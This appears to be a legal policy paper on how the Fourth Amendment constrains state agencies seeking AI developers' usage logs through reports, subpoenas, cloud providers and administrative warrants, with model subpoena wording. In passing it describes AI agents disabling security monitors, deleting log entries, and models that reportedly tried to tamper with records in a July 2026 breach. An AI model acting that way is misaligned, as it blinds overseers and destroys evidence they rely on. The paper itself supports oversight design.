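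The Treasury has since removed most of what they were challenging. Its final rule of August 14, 2026, exempts American companies. Only foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report their foreign owners and the foreign individuals who registered them. The Treasury expects the rule to cover about 28,000 companies in its first year. In *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition*, the government's lawyers, Sauer, McArthur and colleagues (2026), argued that the change had probably made the case moot and that the Fourth Amendment claim would fail under *Shultz* anyway. They did not concede that a compulsory report is a search, and argued only that this one would be reasonable if it were.

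As of early September, the U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *National Small Business United v. Scott Bessent* (2026) showed no decision on the petition. In a separate petition, Texas Top Cop Shop (2026) also asked the justices to decide whether the Corporate Transparency Act's "suspicionless and warrantless searches" violate the Fourth Amendment. Thomson Reuters' *Corporate Transparency Act Challenges Still Pending as SCOTUS Term Wraps Up* explains that states supporting the challengers want a ruling now because a later administration could restore the full reporting duty. A Supreme Court decision against the Act could weaken the legal basis for AI reporting laws.

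Under *Shultz* as it stands, courts would probably uphold the quarterly summaries that California, New York and Illinois require. The summaries reveal more about a company's work than an owner's name and address do, but they are limited to one subject and the developer writes them. A court would probably treat a required "report" of every prompt and output as a demand for raw logs, because it would be neither limited nor selective.

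### Logs on a cloud provider's servers

Many developers rent computing power from cloud companies, so an agency might ask the provider rather than the developer for usage logs. Whether the developer could object under the Fourth Amendment depends on the third-party doctrine. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in checks and deposit slips he had voluntarily given the bank. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same rule to the telephone numbers a person dials. On a broad reading of these cases, almost anything on another company's servers would lose protection.

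The Court narrowed the third-party doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a string of robberies had ordered wireless carriers to hand over records showing which cell sites a suspect's phone had used. The Court held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search, even though the phone had already shared its location with the carriers. It declined to apply the doctrine because the records revealed far more about a person's life than deposit slips or dialed numbers, and because phone users did not share them voluntarily in any meaningful sense. Modern life requires a phone, and a phone reports its location automatically.

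*Chatrie*, decided on June 29, 2026, extended this protection to Google's Location History, a service that users had to switch on. After a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, in 2019, police obtained a warrant requiring Google to find phones within 150 meters around the time of the robbery. Google first supplied data without names and eventually identified three users, including Okello Chatrie. Location History recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within roughly 20 meters, and Google kept the data on its own servers at the time.

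Six justices agreed that the police had conducted a search. Kagan wrote for five of them, applying *Carpenter*. The government argued that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Location History, unlike the phone user in *Carpenter*, who could not avoid creating cell-site records. Kagan replied that almost everything people do on a smartphone requires some kind of opt-in, and that they do not give up their privacy by using ordinary features. The Court sent the question of whether the warrant was valid back to the court of appeals.

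Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but would have dropped the *Katz* test, which he thinks has no basis in the Constitution's text. He asked instead whether the police had searched Chatrie's "papers" or "effects," words from the Amendment. According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), Gorsuch saw the location data as an electronic diary that belonged to Chatrie, even though Google held it for him.

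Alito dissented, and Justices Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett each joined parts of his opinion. He thought the Court should not have decided the issue, because the evidence would probably be admissible anyway and Google had since moved the data onto users' own devices. On the merits, he found that people have no property right in their physical location, and that Chatrie had no reasonable expectation of privacy in a short record, centered on a public place, that he had agreed to share. He also warned about where the ruling might lead. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* lists Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo transactions among his examples.

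There are good reasons to doubt that these rulings protect corporate logs. *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* concern a device that people carry into homes, doctors' offices and political meetings, while a usage log mostly shows people and software at work. A frontier developer also has more choice about sharing its data than a phone user does, because it is a sophisticated customer that can negotiate who may see the data or build its own data center. Both cases also involved criminal investigations. Bonta argued that *Chatrie* does not address laws governing closely regulated industries, but that would help an AI regulator only if AI development counted as a closely regulated industry.

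Other parts of *Chatrie* favor the developer. Kagan compared Location History to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the decision did not depend on this comparison, but thinks it may lead courts to require warrants for other kinds of cloud data. A developer's logs are more like stored documents than like the deposit slips in *Miller*, which bank employees handled in the ordinary course of business. Gorsuch's approach might protect the developer even more clearly, especially if the contract with the provider states that the developer owns the data.

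A court would therefore probably protect the contents of a developer's logs on rented servers, though no ruling settles the point. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (May 2026) found that federal courts had apparently not yet decided even whether users keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in consumer chatbot histories. The provider's own records about its customer, such as how many processors the developer rented and when, look much more like the bank records in *Miller* and probably have no such protection. These records could still help a regulator, since a sudden jump in rented computing might reveal a large training run or a surge in internal use.

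Even if an agency wins the constitutional argument, it may still have to comply with the Stored Communications Act, a federal statute that restricts what communications and cloud companies may disclose about their customers. Depending on the kind of information, the government may need anything from a subpoena to a warrant. A state legislature cannot override these limits, so a state agency would have to use the Act's procedures or ask the developer directly. Some developers run their own data centers, in which case there is no third party whose disclosures the Act would restrict.

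### Eight measures compared

The table assumes that the developer has not consented and that a civil regulator, not the police, is acting.

| Measure | Is it a search? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a public model through an ordinary account | Not a search | Officials see only what the developer offers to any user |
| Duty to retain logs | Not a search | The developer keeps its own records and no official obtains them (*Richards*) |
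| Periodic risk report | Unsettled | Courts have upheld limited reports as reasonable, so the label may matter little (*Shultz*) |
| Demand to the developer for raw logs | Search | Officials obtain private records, and the Supreme Court has rejected the view that document demands are never searches |
| Live feed of log data to an agency | Unsettled, but probably a search if it carries prompts and outputs | The agency obtains the data as the developer creates it; a feed of a few totals might count as a report |
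| Monitoring software that officials install on site | Search | Officials physically intrude on the developer's property to get information (*Jones*) |
| Visit to private offices or systems | Search | Officials enter areas that the developer closes to the public |
| Demand to a cloud provider for the developer's logs | Unsettled | *Chatrie* protects some data on other companies' servers, but it concerned an individual's movements |

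Small drafting choices can change these answers. If a retention law also requires the developer to copy each day's logs to a state server, the state obtains the data and the reasoning in *Richards* no longer covers the law. Encrypting the copies and leaving the only key with the developer might restore the protection, because officials could not read the logs they stored. No court appears to have ruled on such an arrangement. A safer design would keep the logs with the developer and have it send the agency only a short digital fingerprint of each file. The fingerprint would reveal nothing useful about the contents, but it would let the agency check whether anyone had altered the logs if it later obtained them lawfully.

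## Demanding records and reports

A regulator can use an administrative subpoena to demand logs from a developer's own servers. The subpoena needs no probable cause, and a judge becomes involved only if the company resists. Agencies use these subpoenas often, and a 2002 Justice Department report, which the Supreme Court cited in *Patel*, found that the federal executive branch had about 335 separate powers to issue them. The three state frontier AI laws do not expressly grant this power, so a legislature that wants its AI agency to have it must write it into the statute.

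### What the agency must show

The basic standard comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946). The federal Wage and Hour Administrator was investigating whether two newspaper publishers had broken wage and hour law. One subpoena covered all records of each employee's hours and pay since October 1938, and records of the news, advertising and newspapers that crossed state lines. The publishers called this a fishing expedition and argued that the Administrator had to prove the law applied to them before he could demand anything.

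The Court ruled for the Administrator in both cases. Justice Wiley Rutledge wrote that an agency needs neither a pending charge nor the kind of probable cause that supports a warrant. Congress must have authorized the investigation, its purpose must be one that Congress can pursue, and the documents must be relevant. The agency must also specify what it wants and ask for no more than the inquiry needs. Rutledge added that this test "cannot be reduced to formula," because the proper breadth of a subpoena depends on the investigation.

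AI developers could argue, as the publishers did in *Oklahoma Press*, that the law does not cover them. A company might claim that it has not reached the 10^26-operation threshold, or that a model still in training is not yet in internal use. Under that decision, an agency with power to investigate violations can demand the records that would settle the dispute, such as logs of computing power, before anyone decides whether the law applies.

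Four years later, the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950) went further. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had ordered 20 salt producers to stop certain pricing practices, and the companies had filed reports showing they had complied. After about four years, the FTC demanded much more detailed reports within 30 days, including a complete statement of prices and sales terms since January 1944. The FTC had no evidence that anyone had broken the order, and two companies refused to file the new reports.

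Justice Robert Jackson, writing for the Court, compared the agency to a grand jury, which can investigate on mere suspicion or "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. Even "official curiosity" was a good enough motive. But the inquiry had to be within the agency's authority, the demand could not be too indefinite, and the information had to be reasonably relevant.

*Morton Salt* fits the state AI laws well. Under that decision, an agency with subpoena power could ask a large developer for proof that it is following its published framework, even before any incident or whistleblower report.

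The FTC's order also required the companies to write new reports, whereas *Oklahoma Press* concerned existing documents. An AI statute should authorize demands for both, because a regulator might want information that the developer has not recorded, such as how many changes a model made to a training pipeline without human review. The FTC still has the power to require reports, and in January 2024 it used that power to order five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to provide information about AI investments and partnerships.

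An agency can't call just anything a report. One of the salt companies warned that the FTC might next make carmakers file automobiles. Jackson replied that the FTC's power to require reports would stop "considerably short" of that. A developer could object similarly if an agency asked for a copy of the developer's model weights as part of a "report," since the weights are the product.

The classic example of an excessive demand is *Federal Trade Commission v. American Tobacco Co.* (1924), in which the agency claimed unlimited access to the companies' papers. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the claim, calling a government fishing expedition into private corporate papers contrary to the first principles of justice. By 1950 the Court was more tolerant, and Justice Jackson mocked "no fishing expeditions" as a nostalgic slogan. Still, *Oklahoma Press* cited the tobacco case as an example of overbreadth,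 along with a case in which the Court had enforced a subpoena for copies of all of a corporation's letters and telegrams, plus its account books, over 15 months. A court can therefore enforce a large demand if it has a clear purpose and covers a definite period.

Corporations have no privilege against self-incrimination, so a developer cannot refuse to produce its logs on the ground that they would prove a violation. An officer who holds company records cannot invoke the privilege to withhold them either.

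A better argument for the developer, based on *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, is that its logs are so revealing that the agency needs a warrant to obtain them, but this would probably fail against an ordinary subpoena. *Oklahoma Press* treated the subpoenas as raising no question of an actual search, while the newer cases treat some compelled disclosures of data as searches. Still, the *Carpenter* majority expected subpoenas to remain adequate in most investigations, and a regulator that asks a developer for its own business logs, with notice and time to object, is much closer to *Oklahoma Press*.

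### If the company refuses

In January 1982, a Labor Department officer telephoned the manager of a motel and restaurant in Steele, North Dakota, and asked to see two years of payroll records the next morning. The manager put him off. When the officer came in February, he waited in the lobby for up to half an hour and then served a subpoena on another employee. The subpoena required the company to bring certain payroll and sales records to a government office about 25 miles away.

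A federal district judge held that the officer needed a warrant, relying on *Barlow's*. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed in *Donovan v. Lone Steer, Inc.* (1984). The inspectors in *Barlow's* and *Camara* had tried to enter areas closed to the public, whereas this officer had entered only a public lobby, and his subpoena did not authorize him to search anything. The company was protected because it could challenge the subpoena in court before suffering any penalty for refusing.

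A drafter should therefore require the developer to select and deliver copies of its logs. If the agency instead demands a password and browses the developer's systems, the developer can argue that the agency is making an entry, which would require a warrant.

Federal agencies generally cannot enforce their own subpoenas and have to ask a court to order compliance. The company risks contempt only if it disobeys that order, so it gets court review before any penalty. State procedures vary, so a state AI law should specify who hears objections and say that penalties for refusal cannot begin until that person has ruled.

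The trial judge's ruling on a subpoena matters a great deal because appeals courts defer to it. *McLane Co. v. EEOC* (2017) began when a woman lost her job after failing a physical evaluation on her return from maternity leave. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, subpoenaed identifying details of other people who had taken the test. The trial judge thought the details were irrelevant, but the Ninth Circuit reconsidered the question from scratch and disagreed. According to Justia's page on the case, the Supreme Court told the appeals court to ask only whether the trial judge had abused his discretion.

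Appeals courts do not defer to a trial judge who applies the wrong legal test. Garden predicted in *Court unanimously adopts abuse-of-discretion review* that the EEOC would probably still win, because the Ninth Circuit had already found that the trial judge read the agency's authority too narrowly. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the agency again in May 2017.

In a dispute over AI logs, both sides would need to present their technical evidence at the first hearing, because a judge's finding that a demand for several months of logs is or isn't too burdensome would be hard to overturn later. The developer should estimate how much data the demand covers and what it would cost to find and redact it. The agency should have an engineer explain why it needs each category of data.

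### *Patel* and the right to object first

Los Angeles required hotels to record each guest's name and address, the number of people in the party, the guest's vehicle, the dates of the stay, the room, the rate and the method of payment. Guests who paid cash, arrived without a reservation or took a room for less than 12 hours also had to show photo identification. Hotels had to keep these records for 90 days in or next to the reception area and show them to any police officer who asked. Refusal was a crime punishable by up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine, and officers could arrest on the spot.

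Motel operators and a lodging association sued in 2003, and in 2015 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the inspection provision by five votes to four. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the majority, assumed that the inspections served to enforce the record-keeping rule and not to investigate crime. The Court still found the provision unconstitutional because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision maker review a demand before they faced a penalty. Even if police had searched a hotel ten times a day for three months without finding a violation, the owner could have refused the next search only by risking arrest.

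The Court's requirement is fairly easy to meet. A police officer could fill in a simple subpoena form without suspecting that the hotel had broken a rule. If the operator objected, an administrative law judge, who hears disputes within an agency, could decide whether the demand was enforceable. The Court deliberately left open what form the review must take. It had already said in *See* that an inspector in the field may not both make and enforce a demand. *Curing Administrative Search Decay* (Hans 2018) treats that passage as one of the doctrine's original safeguards. An AI agency's investigator can therefore sign the subpoena, but someone else has to rule on the developer's objections.

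The city argued that any delay would give dishonest operators time to falsify their registers. Sotomayor answered that an officer who reasonably suspected tampering could guard the register until a hearing, "which ought not take long." She compared this to holding a suspect's phone while officers apply for a warrant to search it. The police could also get a warrant for the register in advance without telling the hotel.

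Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Clarence Thomas, called the idea of having officers guard the register "equal parts 1984 and Alice in Wonderland." He wrote that it protected a hotel from a quick look at its register by letting officers seize the book or stand around in the lobby. He thought the ordinance was reasonable because it covered a single record and did not let police enter private areas. Cities and towns in at least 41 states had similar laws. Scalia also considered hotels a closely regulated industry, which the majority denied.

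His complaint about guarding the register is weaker for digital logs, because a developer can set aside a protected copy and keep using the originals, while a hotel cannot easily use a book that a police officer is holding.

Justice Samuel Alito, in a dissent that Thomas also joined, would have blocked only the provision's unconstitutional uses instead of striking down the whole provision. He described cases in which police could lawfully use it, such as ordering an operator to produce a register that he had hidden from officers with a search warrant. The majority replied that a court should consider only the searches that the ordinance itself authorizes, and that officers who have a warrant or the owner's consent do not need the ordinance. By the same reasoning, a state that left review out of its AI law could not defend the law by arguing that most developers would cooperate anyway.

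Los Angeles City Attorney Mike Feuer called the decision narrow and said the city could write a new ordinance to satisfy it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High court strikes down L.A. law on motel, hotel registry inspections* (2015). The legal news site SCOTUSblog expected the ruling to force governments to re-examine many other inspection programs. Both assessments make sense, because many laws lacked a review procedure and a legislature could easily add one.

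### Records the law requires

A state can probably make developers keep usage logs, as *Richards* suggests. One argument for letting officials read those logs whenever they like is that a company has no privacy in records the law makes it keep. Federal appeals courts disagreed about a version of this argument in the late 1980s, in cases about a federal rule that required employers to show safety inspectors, on request, the workplace injury logs they had to keep.

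The Eleventh Circuit in *Brock v. Emerson Electric* (1987) and the Sixth Circuit in *McLaughlin v. Kings Island* (1988) held that inspectors needed a warrant or subpoena to see an employer's logs if the employer objected. Neither court questioned the duty to keep the logs. Both rejected the inspectors' demands because the rule let inspectors insist on seeing the logs without any of the safeguards that come with a subpoena or warrant.

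The Fourth Circuit sided with the government in *McLaughlin v. A.B. Chance Co.* (1988). The inspector had come to investigate an employee's complaint, and the court found little expectation of privacy in injury logs that the company's workers had a legal right to see. This reasoning would give the government little help in demanding AI logs. Engineers may be able to read those logs for their jobs, but AI companies keep them confidential, and no general rule gives employees a right to see them.

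*Patel* now supports the employers' side of this disagreement, since the hotels had a right to review even though the law required them to keep their registers. But a retention duty does make a subpoena easier to enforce, because the agency knows the records exist and can ask for them by name, and the company will find it harder to argue that producing them is an unexpected burden.

Mining cases show how an agency can check whether a company's reports are true. Mine operators must report work-related injuries to the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration, which also demanded employees' medical and personnel records to verify those reports. The operators took their challenge to the Seventh Circuit in *Big Ridge, Incorporated v. Federal Mine Safety and Review* (2013). They argued that the agency needed a warrant, that it was invading miners' privacy and that daily penalties for noncompliance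 denied them due process, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *7th Circuit denies petitions seeking review of mine safety regulations*.

In *Big Ridge*, the Seventh Circuit ruled for the agency because the records it demanded were relevant to checking the injury reports. Although mining is a closely regulated industry, the court thought subpoena law suited the case better than the rules on surprise inspections, because inspectors were asking operators for documents, not opening filing cabinets themselves. This reasoning helps an AI regulator because it does not depend on treating AI development like mining. The case supports giving states the power to ask for the assessments and test results behind developers' quarterly summaries.

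The demands in *Big Ridge* were controversial partly because the operators did not think the rules clearly covered medical files. Davidson-Hood and Savit, in the trade magazine *Coal Age*, describe Commissioner Duffy's dissent when a federal commission upheld the demands earlier in the case. Duffy agreed that the agency sometimes needed confidential medical records but wanted it to issue a published rule first, after public comment. An AI law could avoid this dispute by listing the underlying records an agency may request. Its drafters should be wary of copying the daily penalties, because the Seventh Circuit decided *Big Ridge* two years before *Patel*, and penalties that build up before a company can get review would now be much riskier.

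After *Patel*, the Third Circuit struck down a federal inspection scheme in *Free Speech Coalition v. Attorney General* (2016). The scheme required producers of sexually explicit images to keep records proving that their performers were adults and to make those records available to inspectors without a warrant. The court held that the industry was not closely regulated and that inspectors needed warrants. The records were meant to prevent the sexual exploitation of children, which is about as strong a public interest as a government can have, so an AI agency should not expect the danger of a rogue model to excuse it from providing review before a lab must comply.

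Calling a demand a subpoena does not fix this problem if the company has no time to object. In *Zadeh v. Robinson* (2019), investigators from the Texas Medical Board arrived at a doctor's office with a "subpoena instanter," which demanded the records of 16 named patients immediately. An assistant handed them over. The Fifth Circuit held that the search was unconstitutional, despite the modest number of patients, because the doctor had no opportunity for review before complying. The investigators did not have to pay damages because the law had not been clear enough when they acted in 2013.

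A court can block a bulk demand for records because of its scale. In 2018, New York City passed a law to help it find illegal short-term rentals. The law required home-sharing platforms to file monthly reports on their listings in the city, including the host's identity, the address and the number of nights rented. In *Airbnb v. City of New York* (2019), Judge Paul Engelmayer blocked the law before it took effect. He found that it probably violated the Fourth Amendment because it demanded records about all hosts every month, without suspicion of any of them, and had no built-in way for a platform to obtain review. The city could still subpoena records about particular hosts. It later narrowed the law in a settlement.

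Hans had warned about such demands a year earlier, arguing that inspection law developed for buildings and paper files gave little protection against the bulk transfer of data from technology companies, and had proposed that courts require narrower demands. *Airbnb* is a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, so it binds no other court, but developers could cite it, along with the limits in *Shultz*, against a law that made them send every usage log each month.

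### Two demands for usage logs

These cases can guide the wording of a demand. Suppose that a developer reports on March 12, 2027, that one of its coding agents switched off a security monitor three days earlier. The state agency, which has a subpoena power under its AI law, wants to know whether the agent had done this before. A careless official might write:

> Produce all prompts, outputs, usage logs and communications relating to the internal use of artificial intelligence, from all company systems and for all dates. Deliver these records within 24 hours and send new records every day until the agency tells you to stop. The agency will fine you for each day of delay.

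A court would probably quash or drastically narrow this demand. The subject covers almost everything that a frontier developer does. There is no starting date or ending date, and the developer would have to search systems with no connection to the security monitor. The daily updates raise the same problem as the monthly reports in *Airbnb*, while the 24-hour deadline and automatic fines leave no real opportunity for the review that *Patel* requires. A better draft would read:

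> The agency is investigating whether the AI agent identified in your report of March 12, 2027, disabled or tried to disable security monitoring on other occasions, and whether your report was complete. The [Act] authorizes this investigation. For the period from February 8 to March 12, 2027, produce: (1) the agent's usage logs from every session in which it had permission to change monitoring software; (2) its permission settings and the history of changes to them; and (3) security alerts about its attempts to change or disable monitoring. You may replace employees' names with consistent codes. You may also remove customer data and source code that are not needed to understand the agent's actions, if you mark each removal. Deliver the records by April 16, 2027. You may ask the agency to narrow this demand by March 29, and you may ask the court to modify or quash it any time before the delivery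 date. If you ask the court, you need not deliver the disputed records, and no penalty for withholding them will begin, until the court has ruled and given you a date for compliance.

This version would probably survive a challenge if the agency serves it by March 17, which would give the company about a month to respond. It names the investigation and the statute behind it, as *Oklahoma Press* requires, and each category of records relates to the same agent and the same kind of conduct. The records cover just under five weeks, but the agency could defend a longer period if it had a reason, such as the company having first given the agent these permissions in November.

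The step of asking the agency to narrow the demand comes from *Morton Salt*, where the Court declined to consider whether the FTC's order was excessive in practice because neither company had asked the agency to change it. Requiring this step first could also settle many technical disputes at little expense. The developer might show that the logs contain millions of routine entries, and the agency might accept a sample along with every entry that mentions the monitor.

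No case sets a minimum time to object. The court in *Zadeh* rejected an immediate deadline, but a court might accept a few days if the agency had evidence of an urgent danger and someone was available to hear objections quickly. In the same proceeding, the developer could object even to a demand this limited on the basis of trade secrets, attorney-client privilege or the First Amendment.

### Keeping the logs intact during review

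Review takes time, and developers often delete logs automatically after a set period. The better demand therefore needs another paragraph:

> From the moment you receive this demand, keep a complete and unaltered copy of the records it describes. Suspend any automatic deletion that would affect them. Store the copy where no AI agent can change or delete it, and record the name of every person who opens it. This duty ends 30 days after you comply or when a court finally quashes the demand, whichever comes first.

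The ban on access by AI agents exists because an honest developer can still lose evidence if its models tamper with records, as some of OpenAI's models tried to do in the July 2026 breach. The *Patel* majority was thinking of a hotel operator who falsifies a register, but a model with permission to edit its own logs poses the same problem. The developer could also send the agency a digital fingerprint of the protected copy on the first day, so that the agency could detect any later change.

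A developer might argue that an order to freeze its data is a seizure. *Patel* suggested guarding a register only where an officer reasonably suspects tampering, whereas this preservation duty would apply to every demand. But the duty would interfere with the company's property much less than a police guard would, because no official takes or reads the logs and the developer keeps control of the originals. The record-keeping duties in *Richards* and *Patel* suggest that a state can require this much without suspicion. The developer's argument would be stronger if an agency used a vague demand to freeze a company's entire archive for years, so the duty should cover only what the demand describes and should shrink if a court narrows the demand.

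The state should not penalize a developer for withholding logs while it challenges a demand, because *Patel* guarantees review of the demand. But the state can punish a developer for destroying the logs without waiting for a ruling on the demand, since the destruction makes that review pointless. The statute should also let a developer ask for quick relief if preserving the logs turns out to be unexpectedly expensive.

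Sometimes a written duty will not be enough. If the agency has good reason to think employees or models are altering the protected copy, *Patel* supports letting officials secure it until a hearing, although they could not read it before then. If a warning would give someone time to destroy the evidence, the agency should skip the subpoena and ask a judge for a warrant without telling the company.

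## Entering offices and computer systems with an administrative warrant

A subpoena reaches only existing records, and the developer selects which ones to hand over. If an AI agent deleted some log entries, the copy the regulator receives may still look complete. An inspector on site could compare the log with computing records for the same hours and notice that processors were busy while the log was empty. Similarly, permission settings may bar coding agents from switching off monitoring, but the surest way to check is to watch someone tell an agent to do it on a test copy of the system. Engineers also know things that nobody wrote down, such as a workaround their team has used for months.

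Visits also help when models change quickly. Kwon and Casper criticized rules that assess a model at one point in time. An inspection has the same limitation, but it shows the model as it is that day, whereas a quarterly summary may describe a version the company has since retrained.

If the developer objects to a visit, the agency will ordinarily need an administrative warrant. It can talk to willing employees elsewhere without one. In *Barlow's*, the Supreme Court said that an employer has no reasonable expectation of privacy in what employees see in their daily work, and that the government may use what they report. A warrant lets inspectors enter the workplace but does not require anyone there to answer questions. To compel testimony, the agency needs a subpoena.

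### Why *Barlow's* required a warrant

On September 11, 1975, an inspector from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) entered the customer area of an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho, and asked to see the working areas. The company's president, Bill Barlow, asked whether anyone had complained. The inspector said no, and explained that the company had turned up in the agency's selection process. The inspector had no warrant, so Barlow turned him away. In January 1976, OSHA presented a court order. Barlow refused again, then went to court himself.

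Barlow won five to three in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978). Writing for the majority, Justice White objected that the statute gave inspectors "almost unbridled discretion" over when to search and whom. If inspectors needed a warrant, a neutral official would confirm that the inspection was reasonable, that a statute authorized it and that the business was chosen under a plan with specific neutral criteria. The warrant would also tell the owner what the inspectors could look at. White left an exception for closely regulated industries.

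The government's best argument was that an owner who turned an inspector away could fix or hide many safety violations before the inspector returned with a warrant. White replied that most businesses would consent, and that after a refusal the agency could get a warrant *ex parte* (without notice to the business) and return unannounced.

That answer works less well for logs that someone could alter within minutes of a refusal, so an AI agency that fears tampering should get its warrant before it asks to enter. Under *Camara*, officials should in most cases wait for a refusal before seeking a warrant, unless there is a citizen's complaint or another "satisfactory reason for securing immediate entry." The Illinois General Assembly's *Objection to Inspection*, a rule on workplace inspections, already directs officials to seek legal process in advance where circumstances make that desirable or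 necessary.

The statute should let inspectors seek a warrant *ex parte*, meaning without notice to the lab. OSHA (1980) recounted that six months after *Barlow's*, a federal district court ruled that the agency's existing regulation did not let it seek *ex parte* warrants, and issued a preliminary injunction. The agency had to issue a rule to clarify that it could. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Objection to inspection*, *ex parte* warrants are now the preferred way to enter a workplace after a refusal.

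### Two grounds for a warrant

An agency can justify an administrative warrant with specific evidence of a violation, or by showing that it chose the business under reasonable standards for routine inspections. In *Camara*, the U.S. Supreme Court suggested that such standards might depend on the type of building, the condition of the area or the time since the last inspection.

Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting in *Barlow's*, rejected this relaxed standard. He argued that the Constitution forbids warrants without probable cause, and that a routine inspection starts without cause to suspect the business. He would have dropped the warrant requirement and asked only whether the inspection program was reasonable. The majority disagreed, and courts have applied the relaxed standard since.

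In *Camara*, the Supreme Court gave three reasons for finding routine housing inspections reasonable. The public and the courts had long accepted them, no other method was likely to find hidden dangers such as faulty wiring, and the inspections were neither personal nor aimed at finding evidence of crime. Only the second reason clearly applies to AI. Inspections of internal model use have no history, and logs of engineers' prompts are much more personal than wiring. A judge could still approve a routine AI inspection, because the Court said that a valid public interest supports a "suitably restricted" warrant, but the restrictions would have to be tighter than they are for housing.

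The most useful case for AI incident reports concerns how much evidence an agency needs when it seeks a warrant based on a suspected violation. In February 2016, a worker at Mar-Jac Poultry, a chicken plant in Georgia, tried to repair an electrical panel with a non-insulated screwdriver, and an arc flash badly burned his hand and face. The company reported the accident the next day, as federal rules required. Four days after the report, OSHA inspectors arrived and asked to inspect the whole plant. Mar-Jac showed them the accident site and the tools involved and gave them three years of injury logs, but refused to let them inspect the rest of the plant.

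OSHA then applied for a warrant covering a long list of hazards across the plant, and a magistrate judge granted it in full. After a hearing, the same judge recommended quashing the warrant, and the district judge agreed. The Eleventh Circuit affirmed in *United States of America v. Mar-Jac Poultry, Inc.* (2018). It required specific evidence supporting a reasonable suspicion of a violation, which is less than proof that a violation is likely. The accident justified inspecting electrical safety and closely related matters, but the injury logs did not justify a search for unrelated hazards, because an injury can happen without a violation. For example, twelve eye injuries in three years among 1,112 workers did not suggest that the company was mishandling chemicals.

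The opinion is unpublished, so it does not bind later courts, but an AI developer would cite it. Suppose the developer reports that an agent disabled a monitor. The report shows that something went wrong, but the agency still has to connect that failure to a legal duty. The state AI laws make this fairly easy if the developer promised in its published framework to keep monitoring on, since violating the framework violates the statute. The warrant would then cover that agent, the monitor and the permissions that let the agent change the monitor, but not every model in the company.

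The Eleventh Circuit allowed for broader inspections if a company has a pattern of past violations or if the suspected violation "permeates the workplace." An agency might meet the second condition if hundreds of AI agents shared the permission system that had failed.

### Two statutes for sensitive sites

Congress has twice written inspection laws for private sites whose owners had valuable secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 lets international inspectors visit American chemical plants to verify that nobody is making banned weapons. A 2006 law implements the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wider access to nuclear-related sites. The United States joined the Protocol voluntarily and can keep the IAEA away from anything of direct national security significance.

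Under the chemical weapons act, in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, officials must first ask the owner or operator for consent, which that person may withhold "for any reason or no reason." The government can then seek a warrant, normally *ex parte*. The nuclear law has the same sequence. Both laws also make it unlawful to willfully refuse an inspection that they authorize. Together, these provisions seem to mean that a company can safely insist on a warrant but must let the inspectors in once they have one.

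For a routine chemical inspection, the government's affidavit must establish that the plant is subject to inspection, state the purpose, list the areas, items and documents that inspectors will search or seize, and give the earliest time the inspection may start and the latest it may end. It must also show that the choice of site followed the treaty's procedures. If another country has accused the plant of a violation and demanded a "challenge inspection," the act requires a criminal search warrant with full probable cause. That warrant must list the data, equipment and computers that inspectors may examine, which makes it a useful model for AI even though the standard of proof is higher than an AI agency would ordinarily need.

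The nuclear law follows *Barlow's* almost word for word. Under the U.S. Code, the affidavit must show one of two grounds. The first is probable cause, based on specific evidence, to believe that a required report is wrong or incomplete and that the site holds evidence of this. The second is that the site was selected under a "reasonable general administrative plan based upon specific neutral criteria." An AI law could include both grounds. The first would suit an agency that doubts a developer's quarterly summary.

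Congress also limited who may take part in inspections. An FBI agent accompanies each chemical inspection team, except at plants that destroy the government's own chemical weapons, while U.S. law bars OSHA and Environmental Protection Agency staff. The nuclear law bars both agencies and mine-safety officials from private sites, and each law keeps the number of American escorts to a minimum. An AI law should copy these bans, which stop other regulators from using an arms-control visit to look for unrelated violations. It should leave out the FBI agent, who presumably comes to watch the foreign inspectors. In an inspection by an American civil agency, the agent's presence would invite the argument that the visit was really a criminal investigation.

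Both laws put research, pricing, personnel and patent data off limits unless the treaty requires access. Copying that list unchanged into an AI inspection law would defeat the law's purpose, because much of what developers do with internal models is research. Limits on copying the material and on who sees it would protect the company better.

The chemical weapons act strongly protects companies' confidential information after an inspection. It exempts confidential business information from public-records requests, although congressional committees can ask for it and other agencies can receive it for enforcement. The government may publish such information in the national interest, but it must normally give the company 30 days' notice and hold a hearing if the company objects. Under the U.S. Code, an official who knowingly leaks the information faces up to five years in prison. A company can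 also sue the United States over stolen or leaked secrets, and once it makes an initial showing, the U.S. Code requires the government to disprove the claim.

These confidentiality rules would help an AI agency persuade a judge that its inspection was reasonable, but they don't replace a warrant. They would also make labs more likely to consent, and most inspections happen by consent.

### Choosing among five companies

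A neutral plan is meant to stop officials from singling out a business they dislike. A lottery does this well in a city with 50,000 buildings, but it offers very little protection when there are only five frontier developers, because each will be selected repeatedly and an official with a grudge can wait for a particular company's turn.

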